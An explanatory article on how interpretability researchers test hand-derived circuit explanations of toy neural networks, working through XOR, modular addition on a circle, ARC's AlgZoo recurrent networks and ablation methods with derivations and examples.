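# How researchers validate hand-derived explanations of toy-model circuits

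## What a hand-derived explanation of a small network claims

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers. A computer program sets those numbers by working through examples, and nobody decides in advance what steps the finished calculation will take. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those steps are. Some of its most detailed results come from toy models, which are networks small enough to study whole and trained on a task with a known correct answer, such as adding two numbers. A researcher trains one, examines it by hand, and writes an explanation of how it gets from question to answer. The explanation usually describes a circuit, which is the set of parts and connections in the network that together carry out the computation.

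An explanation can be detailed, fit a good deal of evidence and still be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. It treats a description as a hypothesis until it is tested, and criticizes researchers for commonly mistaking hypotheses for conclusions.

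### The parts of a small network

A network takes numbers as input, so researchers typically represent a symbol as a list with one slot per possible symbol, putting a 1 in that symbol's slot and zeros elsewhere. In a task that uses the numbers 0 to 4, for example, 3 becomes $[0,0,0,1,0]$. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common one is ReLU, $\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of its inputs. The value a neuron or layer takes on a particular input is its activation. At the end, the network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and its output is the answer with the highest logit.

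Training starts from random weights. The training program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, then slightly adjusts every weight to lower it, and repeats this thousands of times. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. Different seeds give different trained networks, even when all of them answer every question correctly.

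Two designs are common in toy-model work. One is the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. At every step it computes the next state by applying the same weights to the old state and the new item.

A one-layer transformer looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each input item. Its attention heads then move information between positions in proportions that depend on the items. A layer of ReLU neurons processes the combined information, and a final set of weights turns the result into logits.

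### One function, many methods

Take the task of deciding whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ (logicians call this XOR). Two ReLU neurons are enough, and there is more than one way to set them up:

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x+y-1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{ReLU}(x-y)+\text{ReLU}(y-x)$$

The first formula counts the ones and subtracts two if both inputs are on. The second computes the difference between the inputs in each direction. They give identical outputs on all four possible inputs, so no test on the task itself can distinguish them. Their internal activations differ, however. When both inputs are 1, the neurons in the first have activations 2 and 1, while those in the second are both at zero. Their outputs also differ outside the task, since at $x=y=0.5$ the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

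A function is a table of inputs and answers, and a method is a way of filling in the table. The researcher chose the toy model's function, so only its method is in question. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue generally that input-output behaviour is insufficient evidence about the mechanism that produces it. Having the weights is not enough either. One could write out any network in full as an enormous formula, but they consider that formula, by itself, useless for explaining what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say the strange feature of the field is that researchers can measure everything exactly and still not understand the system.

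Many different explanations can fit the same small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Each of these circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. In their wider set of experiments, no network had exactly one such reading.

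These counts rest on a fairly lenient standard, since a circuit that works alone need not be what the intact network relies on. But the team also tried a stricter standard, in which changing an internal value has to change the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. Two candidate algorithms both passed, in 159 different placements. Méloux and colleagues concede that this may not matter to someone who only wants an explanation for predicting and controlling the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the network goes through definite steps and that an explanation has to describe those steps correctly, so they would reject a rival account that only reaches the same outputs.

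### An example: adding on a circle

The best-known explanation of a toy model comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in training. They concluded that it uses trigonometry to find the answer, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary.

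In their account the embedding places each number on a circle. The number $a$ sits at angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the point as a cosine and a sine. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. The attention heads and ReLU neurons then combine the two points into a point at the sum of their angles, $w_k(a+b)$. With $\alpha$ short for the first angle, $w_k a$, and $\beta$ for the second, $w_k b$, the school identities for this are

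$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\,\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

Going past a full turn brings one back to the start, which takes care of the remainder for free. Finally the output weights compare the combined point with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))=\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c)+\sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This is largest, at 1, when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

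A small case makes it concrete. Take $3+4$ modulo 5 at frequency 1, so that each unit is 72 degrees. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 sits at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give

$$\cos = (-0.809)(0.309)-(-0.588)(-0.951)\approx-0.809$$
$$\sin = (-0.588)(0.309)+(-0.809)(-0.951)\approx 0.588$$

which is the point at 144 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The scores are:

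| Candidate answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $\cos(72^\circ\times(7-c))$ | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

So the answer is 2, as it should be.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the runner-up, which scores 0.998. The network in the 2023 account therefore adds the cosines from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The correct answer scores 1 at all five, while a wrong answer's score varies with the frequency. For instance, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer totals about 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

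Nanda and colleagues supported the account with evidence from weights, activations and ablations (removing parts to see what changes). *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes addition as fully reverse-engineered. Other teams have since found that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different method, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

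### Four kinds of claim

The story about circles contains several claims that could fail separately.

One claim is that the network computes the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$ as intermediate results. To support it, a researcher has to find those quantities in the activations and then show that later steps use them. Finding them is weaker evidence, because a quantity can be recoverable from the activations even if the network never uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples even though the word plays no role in how the pond works.

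Even the finding needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which simple classifiers used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was favourable. The classifiers scored well above chance at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers using copies of BERT with random weights.

This kind of claim also depends on the choice of vocabulary. Networks that learn multiplication modulo a prime looked messy to researchers who searched for the same circles that are used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes the messiness to how the networks were measured. Every nonzero number modulo 5 is a power of 2 (1, 2, 4 and 3 are the powers 0 to 3), so one can multiply 3 by 4 by adding their exponents, 3 and 2. The sum is 5, and $2^5$ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, as does 3 × 4. When the numbers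 are ordered by exponent, the network's multiplication becomes addition on a circle.

A hand-derived explanation also specifies where each step happens. The 2023 account puts the circles in the embedding and the comparison with candidate answers in the output weights. Interventions, which are deliberate changes to internal values, can provide supporting evidence. Disturbing the named part should change the predicted quantity and leave others the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a drop in performance shows only that a part matters. Several accounts of its job may predict the same drop, and other parts may compensate for the damage. Hu, Jiang and colleagues ask researchers to derive predictions that separate the rival accounts before intervening.

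A claim about how the network does the arithmetic is more detailed. The identities above require products of cosines, but a ReLU neuron can't multiply one input by another. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Nanda and colleagues established that the ReLU layer outputs the right combinations, but not how it produces them, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. Yip and colleagues explained this step for a related network that adds modulo 59 with its attention held constant. In that network, each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the areas add up to a multiple of the cosine the network needs. Supporting a claim about the arithmetic requires a formula, derived from the weights, that predicts what the layer does. A table of the layer's outputs for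 every input would describe its behavior perfectly without explaining how it computes them.

The last kind of claim is about how training produces the method. Nanda and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later generalises. They claimed that the circle method builds up gradually before the sudden improvement. Testing this requires copies of the network saved during training, or a changed training set-up with a predicted result, because the finished weights cannot settle it. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) predicts that the long memorising phase should disappear if an architecture blocks the routes to memorising that do not use circles.

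The claims in a hand-derived explanation partly match three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished: the function a system performs, the series of computations that achieves it, and the physical parts that carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges interpretability researchers to work with these levels. However, Marr's scheme has no level for training, which is a real omission for a trained network. It also doesn't specify whether an explanation covers a single trained network or every network the same training recipe produces. The explanation's author has to state which, because it may be right about one network and wrong about another trained from a different seed.

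### Faithful, complete, necessary, sufficient

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs. Many papers use the word for something easier to measure. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads and found that, with every other head neutralised, it favoured the right name 87% as strongly as the whole model did.

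Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. The two XOR formulas above give identical outputs, so each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but neither is explanatorily faithful because their intermediate values differ. In practice, authors move from claiming the first kind of faithfulness to claiming the second. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and repeatedly found scores such as faithfulness offered as support for causal claims, without the assumptions needed to connect the scores to those claims.

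A circuit can also match the network's behaviour while leaving out half of its internal parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The circuit containing only $A$ always gives the right output, and so does the circuit containing only $B$, so each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the output instead required both copies to be 1, each part would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

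A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. To test for this, Wang and colleagues remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network and see whether the two still behave alike. If they removed $A$ from the $A$-only circuit, nothing would remain, but the full network would still work through $B$, so the circuit is incomplete. Their GPT-2 circuit still behaved like the model when they removed parts at random, but a deliberate search for damaging removals found sets that made the two differ by 87% of the original lead. They also require minimality, meaning that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Researchers still apply all three criteria, for example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), where the final circuit scores higher alone than the intact model does, which is good performance but strictly a mismatch with the model.

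Removing just $A$ or just $B$ changes nothing, so a researcher who only removes one part at a time may conclude that neither matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that most current methods for finding circuits have this problem. Forcing a part on avoids it in the two-copy example. Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 flips the output to 1, and so does setting $B$ to 1. Only the circuit with both parts predicts both results.

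Real language models can also have this kind of spare capacity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) took small language models that answered a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar" and replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the film's main character. The models then preferred "Simba". In one model, replacing 4 of the 12 was enough. Of the 28 cases across all the riddles where replacing the full group changed the answer, 17 had two non-overlapping sets of neurons, either of which could change the answer alone.

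## Deriving an explanation and comparing it with the trained weights

A network's weights determine its output on every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. The most direct test of an explanation is therefore to work out which weights it requires and check whether the trained network has them. The procedure goes like this:

1. Write each step of the explanation as an equation in the network's inputs, activations and weights.
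2. Remove differences between sets of weights that cannot affect the output, such as the order of the neurons.
3. Derive from the equations what sign and size each weight should have, and what mistakes a network with such weights would make.
4. Compare these predictions with the trained weights and the measured mistakes.

The networks in *AlgZoo* (2026) are good material for this. The collection comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, and its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. They put a lot of work into one with 432 but did not fully understand it.

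### The network's equations

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Positions start at 0, so the answer for the list 4, 9, 7 is 2, the position of the 7. ARC measures accuracy on lists of random numbers drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are negative.

Each is a recurrent network with $d$ hidden neurons. It reads $n$ numbers, $x_0$ to $x_{n-1}$, and updates its hidden state $h$ after each one:

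$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\text{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right),\qquad \text{logits}=W^{oh}h_n$$

The three $W$s are matrices of weights. $W^{hi}$ has one weight from the input to each neuron. $W^{hh}$ connects the old hidden state to the new one, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. $W^{oh}$ turns the final hidden state into one logit for each position. The total is $d+d^2+nd$ weights, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

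An explanation has to use the same symbols as the network's equations. For example, the claim that the network remembers the largest number so far can be tested only once the researcher names the entry of $h_t$, or the combination of entries, that should equal that maximum after $t$ steps.

### Differences that do not matter

Two trained networks of the same kind can have quite different weights even if they do exactly the same thing.

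The order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges the weight matrices without changing any logit. Automated tools for reading weights must account for this too. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) adapts for recurrent networks a type of layer that takes weights as input and, when the neurons are reordered, changes only the order of its output.

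Scale is arbitrary too. For any positive number $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. One can therefore multiply all the weights coming into a neuron by $c$, divide all the weights going out of it by $c$, and get an exactly equivalent network. (A neuron's weight to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it stays the same.) Take this made-up network with two neurons:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.25\\4&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0.5\\2&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

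The weight from the top neuron to the bottom one is 16 times the weight in the other direction, but this difference comes only from how the neurons are scaled. If one doubles the scale of the top neuron and halves the scale of the bottom one, all ten weights become 1 or −1. An explanation based on one neuron dominating the other would therefore not explain how the network works.

ARC's *AlgZoo* uses this freedom to "standardize" a network, choosing each neuron's scale so that its input weight is 1 or −1. If a neuron's input weight is zero, its scale has to be set another way, for instance by its largest outgoing weight. Some quantities, such as the product of the weights around a loop, don't need standardizing because they stay the same whatever the scales. In the example, $4\times0.25 = 1$, and the product is 1 both before and after rescaling.

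Rescaling cannot change the sign of a weight. The factor $c$ has to be positive because $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ is not $-\text{ReLU}(z)$. This depends on the nonlinear function. With tanh, another common choice, one can flip a neuron's sign freely but can't rescale it.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which is highest, so in a network with two possible answers, only the difference between the two logits matters.

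### Ten parameters, two numbers

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two neurons and takes two numbers as input. It should output the index of the second-largest number, which here is the smaller one, so the correct output is 1 if $x_0>x_1$ and 0 if $x_1>x_0$. The network gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong.

A natural guess is that the network subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign of the result. A ReLU neuron can't hold a negative value, so storing $x_0$ takes two neurons with input weights of opposite signs, one for positive values and one for negative values. When $x_1$ arrives, the neuron with the positive input weight (the plus neuron) adds $x_1$, and to compute a difference it has to subtract whatever is left of $x_0$. This requires a negative weight from the plus neuron to itself and a positive weight from the minus neuron, which holds $-x_0$ when $x_0$ is negative.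 The same argument with the signs reversed covers the minus neuron. At the output, an active plus neuron means $x_1$ is larger and should favour answer 0, and an active minus neuron should favour answer 1.

After standardising the trained network, ARC found

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{oh}\text{ with signs }\begin{pmatrix}+&-\\-&+\end{pmatrix}$$

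where $p$ and $s$ lie between 0 and 1, and $q$ and $r$ are at least 1 (the letters are added here for convenience). All ten signs fit the guess. The sizes are looser, because exact subtraction would need all four letters to equal 1.

To find out whether that matters, one follows the two numbers through. If $x_0$ is positive, the plus neuron holds $x_0$ after the first step and the minus neuron holds 0. After the second step the two neurons hold

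$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-px_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{ReLU}(rx_0-x_1)$$

If $x_0$ is negative, the plus neuron's final value is $\text{ReLU}(x_1-qx_0)$ and the minus neuron's is $\text{ReLU}(sx_0-x_1)$. Let $\Delta$ be the logit for answer 1 minus the logit for answer 0. It equals $v$ times the minus neuron's value minus $u$ times the plus neuron's value, where $v$ and $u$ are positive and each is the sum of the absolute values of that neuron's two output weights. The network is right when $\Delta$ is positive for $x_0>x_1$ and negative for $x_1>x_0$.

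Once it is clear which neurons are on, the ReLUs drop out and $\Delta$ is just a weighted sum, $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$. A function like this, made of flat pieces joined at their edges, is piecewise linear. The neurons add no constants to their sums, so doubling both inputs doubles everything, and the edges between the pieces are straight lines running out from the point (0, 0). There are six pieces:

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Neurons on at the end | $a_0$ | $a_1$ |
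|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above $rx_0$ | plus | $up$ | $u$ |
| positive | between $px_0$ and $rx_0$ | both | $up+vr$ | $u+v$ |
| positive | below $px_0$ | minus | $vr$ | $v$ |
| negative | above $sx_0$ | plus | $uq$ | $u$ |
| negative | between $qx_0$ and $sx_0$ | both | $uq+vs$ | $u+v$ |
| negative | below $qx_0$ | minus | $vs$ | $v$ |

In the four pieces with a single active neuron, the network is always right. For example, if $x_0$ is positive and $x_1$ is above $rx_0$, then $\Delta=u(px_0-x_1)$. Since $r$ is at least 1 and $p$ is at most 1, $x_1$ is larger than both $x_0$ and $px_0$, so $\Delta$ is negative, as it should be. The other three pieces work the same way, and the exact values of the weights don't matter in any of the four.

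That leaves the two pieces where both neurons are on, which contain the line $x_0=x_1$, where the correct answer changes. The network's answer changes where $a_0x_0=a_1x_1$, and this line coincides with $x_0=x_1$ only if $a_0=a_1$. When ARC computed the coefficients from the trained weights, they were equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 in both pieces. So $r can be larger than 1 with little loss of accuracy, provided $p$ is below 1 by a compensating amount.

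From this one can predict the error rate without running the network on any examples. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 tilts the line by about half that in radians, or 1/4,096. The network errs in two thin wedges, one for positive and one for negative numbers, with a combined angle of 1/2,048. With Gaussian inputs every direction from (0, 0) is equally likely, so the error rate is this angle divided by a full turn:

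$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

ARC reports that this is very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to reach the same precision. The explanation also predicts that the pairs the network gets wrong are near-ties. The network could get 1 and 1.0002 wrong, if the line tilts that way, but not 1 and 1.01.

The signs alone would have been much weaker evidence. Suppose a network has the same pattern, but $p$ and $s$ are 0.5, $q$ and $r$ are 2, and $u$ equals $v$. In both middle pieces $a_0$ is then 1.25 times $a_1$, and each wedge is more than 6 degrees wide. This network passes every check on signs and ranges, but it gets about 1 pair in 28 wrong, around 450 times as many mistakes as the trained network. The two networks differ in the balance between $a_0$ and $a_1$, which depends on the sizes of the weights.

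In its write-up, ARC derives the argument from the trained weights, so the match with the sign pattern isn't a prediction that could have failed. The error rate is a better test, because the derivation doesn't use any measured errors and could have given a quite different number. ARC scores explanations by how surprising they leave the network's performance and by how accurate their estimates are relative to the computing power used. It is fairly comfortable calling this network fully understood.

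### Building the network by hand

If the explanation is right, it should be possible to write down weights that carry it out, with no training. ARC gives these:

$$\text{input: }W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{hidden state: }W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{output: }W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The lopsided example above turns into exactly this network after rescaling and a swap of its two neurons.

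After the first number the hidden state is $(\text{ReLU}(x_0),\text{ReLU}(-x_0))$. The second step only ever uses the difference between these two entries, and $\text{ReLU}(x_0)-\text{ReLU}(-x_0)=x_0$ whatever the sign of $x_0$. The plus neuron therefore receives $x_1-x_0$ and the minus neuron receives $x_0-x_1$, so the final hidden state is

$$h_2=\left(\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_0),\ \text{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)\right)$$

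The output weights subtract one entry from the other. The logit for answer 0 is $x_1-x_0$, the logit for answer 1 is $x_0-x_1$, and the difference is

$$\Delta=(x_0-x_1)-(x_1-x_0)=2(x_0-x_1)$$

This has the right sign for every pair of unequal numbers, so the network is 100% accurate.

With inputs (3, 1), the hidden state after the first number is (3, 0). The plus neuron then receives $-3+0+1=-2$, which ReLU turns into 0, and the minus neuron receives $3-0-1=2$. The final state is (0, 2), the logits are −2 and 2, and the answer is position 1, where the smaller number is. $\Delta$ is 4, which is twice 3 − 1.

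With (−1, −3), the first number activates the minus neuron instead, and the hidden state is (0, 1). The plus neuron then receives $0+1-3=-2$ and the minus neuron receives $0-1+3=2$. The final state is again (0, 2), and the answer is again position 1, since −3 is smaller than −1. The two pairs end in the same state because the first number is larger by 2 in both. Negative inputs are worth including in a check like this because a network with only the plus neuron would store nothing for −1.

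Even in this case, the hand-built network doesn't exactly match the trained one. The hand-built network has all four letters equal to 1, so the pieces where both neurons are on have no width, and exactly one neuron is on at the end unless the numbers tie. If the trained network's $p$ is below 1 or its $r$ is above 1, both of its neurons are on for some pairs of positive numbers that are close together. Still, each trained neuron has a hand-built counterpart with the same signs and the same role, and the derivation accounts for the remaining difference, including the error it causes.

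### Thirty-two parameters

With four neurons and a list of three numbers, the network is 98.5% accurate. ARC could have checked each linear piece separately, but its researchers did not consider that an adequate explanation. Every neuron can be on or off at every step, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list, and a check of every piece soon becomes longer than the list of weights.

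The researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. A symmetry is a change to the inputs whose effect is already known. In the hand-built network for two numbers, for example, reversing the sign of both inputs swaps the values of the plus and minus neurons, which reverses the sign of $\Delta$. Checking the pairs with a positive $x_0$ therefore covers the rest. In a trained network such symmetries hold only roughly, so using one saves effort but loses some accuracy. Jacob Hilton, the ARC researcher who wrote the AlgZoo post, derived two estimates of the network's accuracy that use different approximate symmetries and need different amounts of computing.

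ARC thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of this network, but concedes that this is less clear than for the ten-parameter one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy. The trained network gets 1.5% of lists wrong, so the two must give different answers on at least 1.49% of lists, and the hand-built network can't be an exact description of the trained one. An explanation of the trained network also has to account for its errors.

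### Sixteen neurons, ten numbers

The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate and has too many linear pieces to examine one by one. ARC instead looked for small groups of neurons that take almost no input from the rest of the network, so that it could analyse each group separately.

Neurons 2 and 4 form one (the numbers are arbitrary labels). After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1, and rounding them gives these updates, where $n_2$ and $n_4$ are the old activations and $x$ is the number coming in:

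$$n_2\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(n_2+n_4),\qquad n_4\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4)$$

The sum $n_2+n_4$ is always the running maximum, the largest number so far (or 0 if no positive number has come up yet). This holds at the start because both neurons start at 0. Suppose it holds at some step, with a maximum of $M$, and the next number is $x$. Neuron 2 then becomes $M$, and neuron 4 becomes $\text{ReLU}(x-M)$, which is the amount by which $x$ exceeds $M$, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is the new maximum, so the result holds at the next step and, by induction, at every step. Neuron 2 is the running maximum from one step ago, and neuron 4 is the latest increase.

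Two more neurons, 6 and 7, take their input almost entirely from this pair:

$$n_6\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(n_2-x),\qquad n_7\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(n_2+n_4-x)$$

Neuron 7 is the running maximum minus the number that has just come in. Neuron 6 is nearly the same, but it uses the older maximum in neuron 2, so its maximum leaves out the number before the latest one. Neuron 1 combines all four:

$$n_1\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(n_2+n_4+n_6-n_7-x)$$

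Working this through gives another maximum minus the latest number, this time leaving out the number two places before the latest. The rounded equations produce the following activations on the list 2, 5, 7, 3, 4:

| After reading | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Neuron 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Neuron 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
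| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

In the last column, neuron 7 holds 7 − 4 = 3. Neuron 6 leaves out the 3, which isn't the maximum, so it also holds 3. Neuron 1 leaves out the 7, so its maximum drops to 5 and it holds 5 − 4 = 1. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because they fall only when the missing number is the largest, and then to the second-largest.

By the end of a ten-number list, neurons 2, 6 and 1 handle the cases where the number left out is the last, second-to-last and third-to-last, respectively. ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that computes the leave-one-out maxima for all ten positions. This network uses 22 hidden neurons and reaches 99% accuracy.

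### Whether the trained network uses the same method

The hand-built network shows only that this architecture can find the second-largest number through leave-one-out maxima. It doesn't show that training arrived at the same method, even though five neurons in the 432-parameter trained network fit the explanation and the hand-built network works better than the original. Likewise, either of the two XOR formulas works when built by hand, regardless of which one a given network has learned.

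The hand-built network can't match the trained one neuron for neuron, because it has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16. Their accuracies also differ, so the two must disagree on at least 3.7% of lists. The leave-one-out account could still be right, since the trained network might store the other maxima as combinations of several neurons, but nobody has shown that it does.

ARC acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete. It explained only the five neurons with few strong connections. Most of the other 11 have strong connections to many neurons, so there is no small group to isolate. ARC also has no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained neurons. Nor did it account for the error from rounding the weights, which grows for more complicated neurons because their formulas use the rounded formulas of simpler ones. Small discrepancies can build up over ten steps.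 For example, if the weights that maintain neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum that arrived in first position would lose 17% of its value by the end. Because of these gaps, ARC could not use its explanation to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and it posed that problem as a challenge to other researchers.

In the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*, one reader modeled the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit accounted for 99.2% of the variation (closer to 95% in some subsets). ARC's formulas imply an equation of this form for neurons 1, 6 and 7, with coefficients that switch between 0 and 1, so the two results support each other for those neurons. However, ARC's post contains no derivation for neuron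 8, and the reader acknowledged that they could only partly explain how the weights produce the fitted pattern.

Another reader found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the unexplained neurons contribute to the computation. When the same reader set all but the two largest numbers to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This points to interference from the smaller numbers as the cause of its mistakes, but doesn't explain how they interfere.

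Hilton asked whether the readers' findings could be turned into an estimate of accuracy, and noted that this would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In ARC's usage, seeing two neurons rise and fall together on 100 examples doesn't justify assuming that they do so in general. One reader responded by applying the piecewise linear argument on a larger scale, working out which ReLUs are on at each step when a list contains just two nonzero numbers. Once these are known, every step is linear, and the steps multiply together into a single matrix for each pair of positions. But the network makes no mistakes when only the two largest numbers are present, so the analysis doesn't cover the 4.7% of full lists that the network gets wrong. In a later comment, Hilton could recall no other specific effort on these networks in the previous six months, and called the progress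 "fairly marginal".

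## Removing parts of the network to test what matters

Researchers can use ablation to find out which parts of a network matter even when its weights are too tangled to read, as most are in the 432-parameter network. Ablation requires no theory of how a part works, but researchers must make several decisions that can completely change the result.

### Setting up an ablation

1. Choose the part. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a connection between two parts (an edge) or, in a network that adds on a circle, a single frequency. In a recurrent network, also choose the steps at which to remove it.
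2. Choose a replacement value. The next layer has to receive some number, so "removing" a part always means putting something else in its place.
3. Choose the inputs on which to run the network.
4. Choose the measure, such as accuracy, the lead of the right answer's logit over a wrong one, or the distance between the altered network's outputs and the original's.
5. Choose a control, such as an equally large set of parts picked at random.

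There are four common replacement values:

| Method | Replacement value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 on every input | Performance when the part is silent |
| Mean ablation | The part's average activation over the chosen inputs | Performance without the part's variation from input to input |
| Resample ablation | The part's activation on another input | Performance with a real value that belongs to the wrong input |
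| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the network's outputs closest to the original | The best performance possible without information from the part |

Resample ablation can take its replacement activations from a random input or a matched one. For the sentence about Mary and John, a matched input would be the same sentence with different names, so that the replacements differ from the original activations mainly in the information the task depends on.

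Researchers remove, or ablate, a circuit to test whether it is necessary, and ablate everything else to test whether it is sufficient. They often compare results on a scale where the whole network scores 1 and a network with every part ablated scores 0. On this scale, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit as perfect if it scores 1 on its own and the rest of the network scores 0 without it.

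The number of parts whose removal breaks a task can differ greatly from the number that can perform the task alone. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the 20 highest-ranked edges brought the score below 0.1 in all four language models, although the circuits that could do the task alone were often large.

### One neuron, several results

The hand-built network for two numbers shows how much the replacement value matters. It ends with a plus neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$, and a minus neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$, and answers 0 if the plus neuron is larger and 1 if the minus neuron is. We assume it breaks ties at random. The inputs are standard Gaussian numbers, so each is the larger half the time. The intact network is always right.

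Now replace the final value of the minus neuron with zero. If $x_1$ is larger, the plus neuron is positive and the network is still right. If $x_0$ is larger, both neurons are at zero and the network guesses. Accuracy is

$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)=75\%$$

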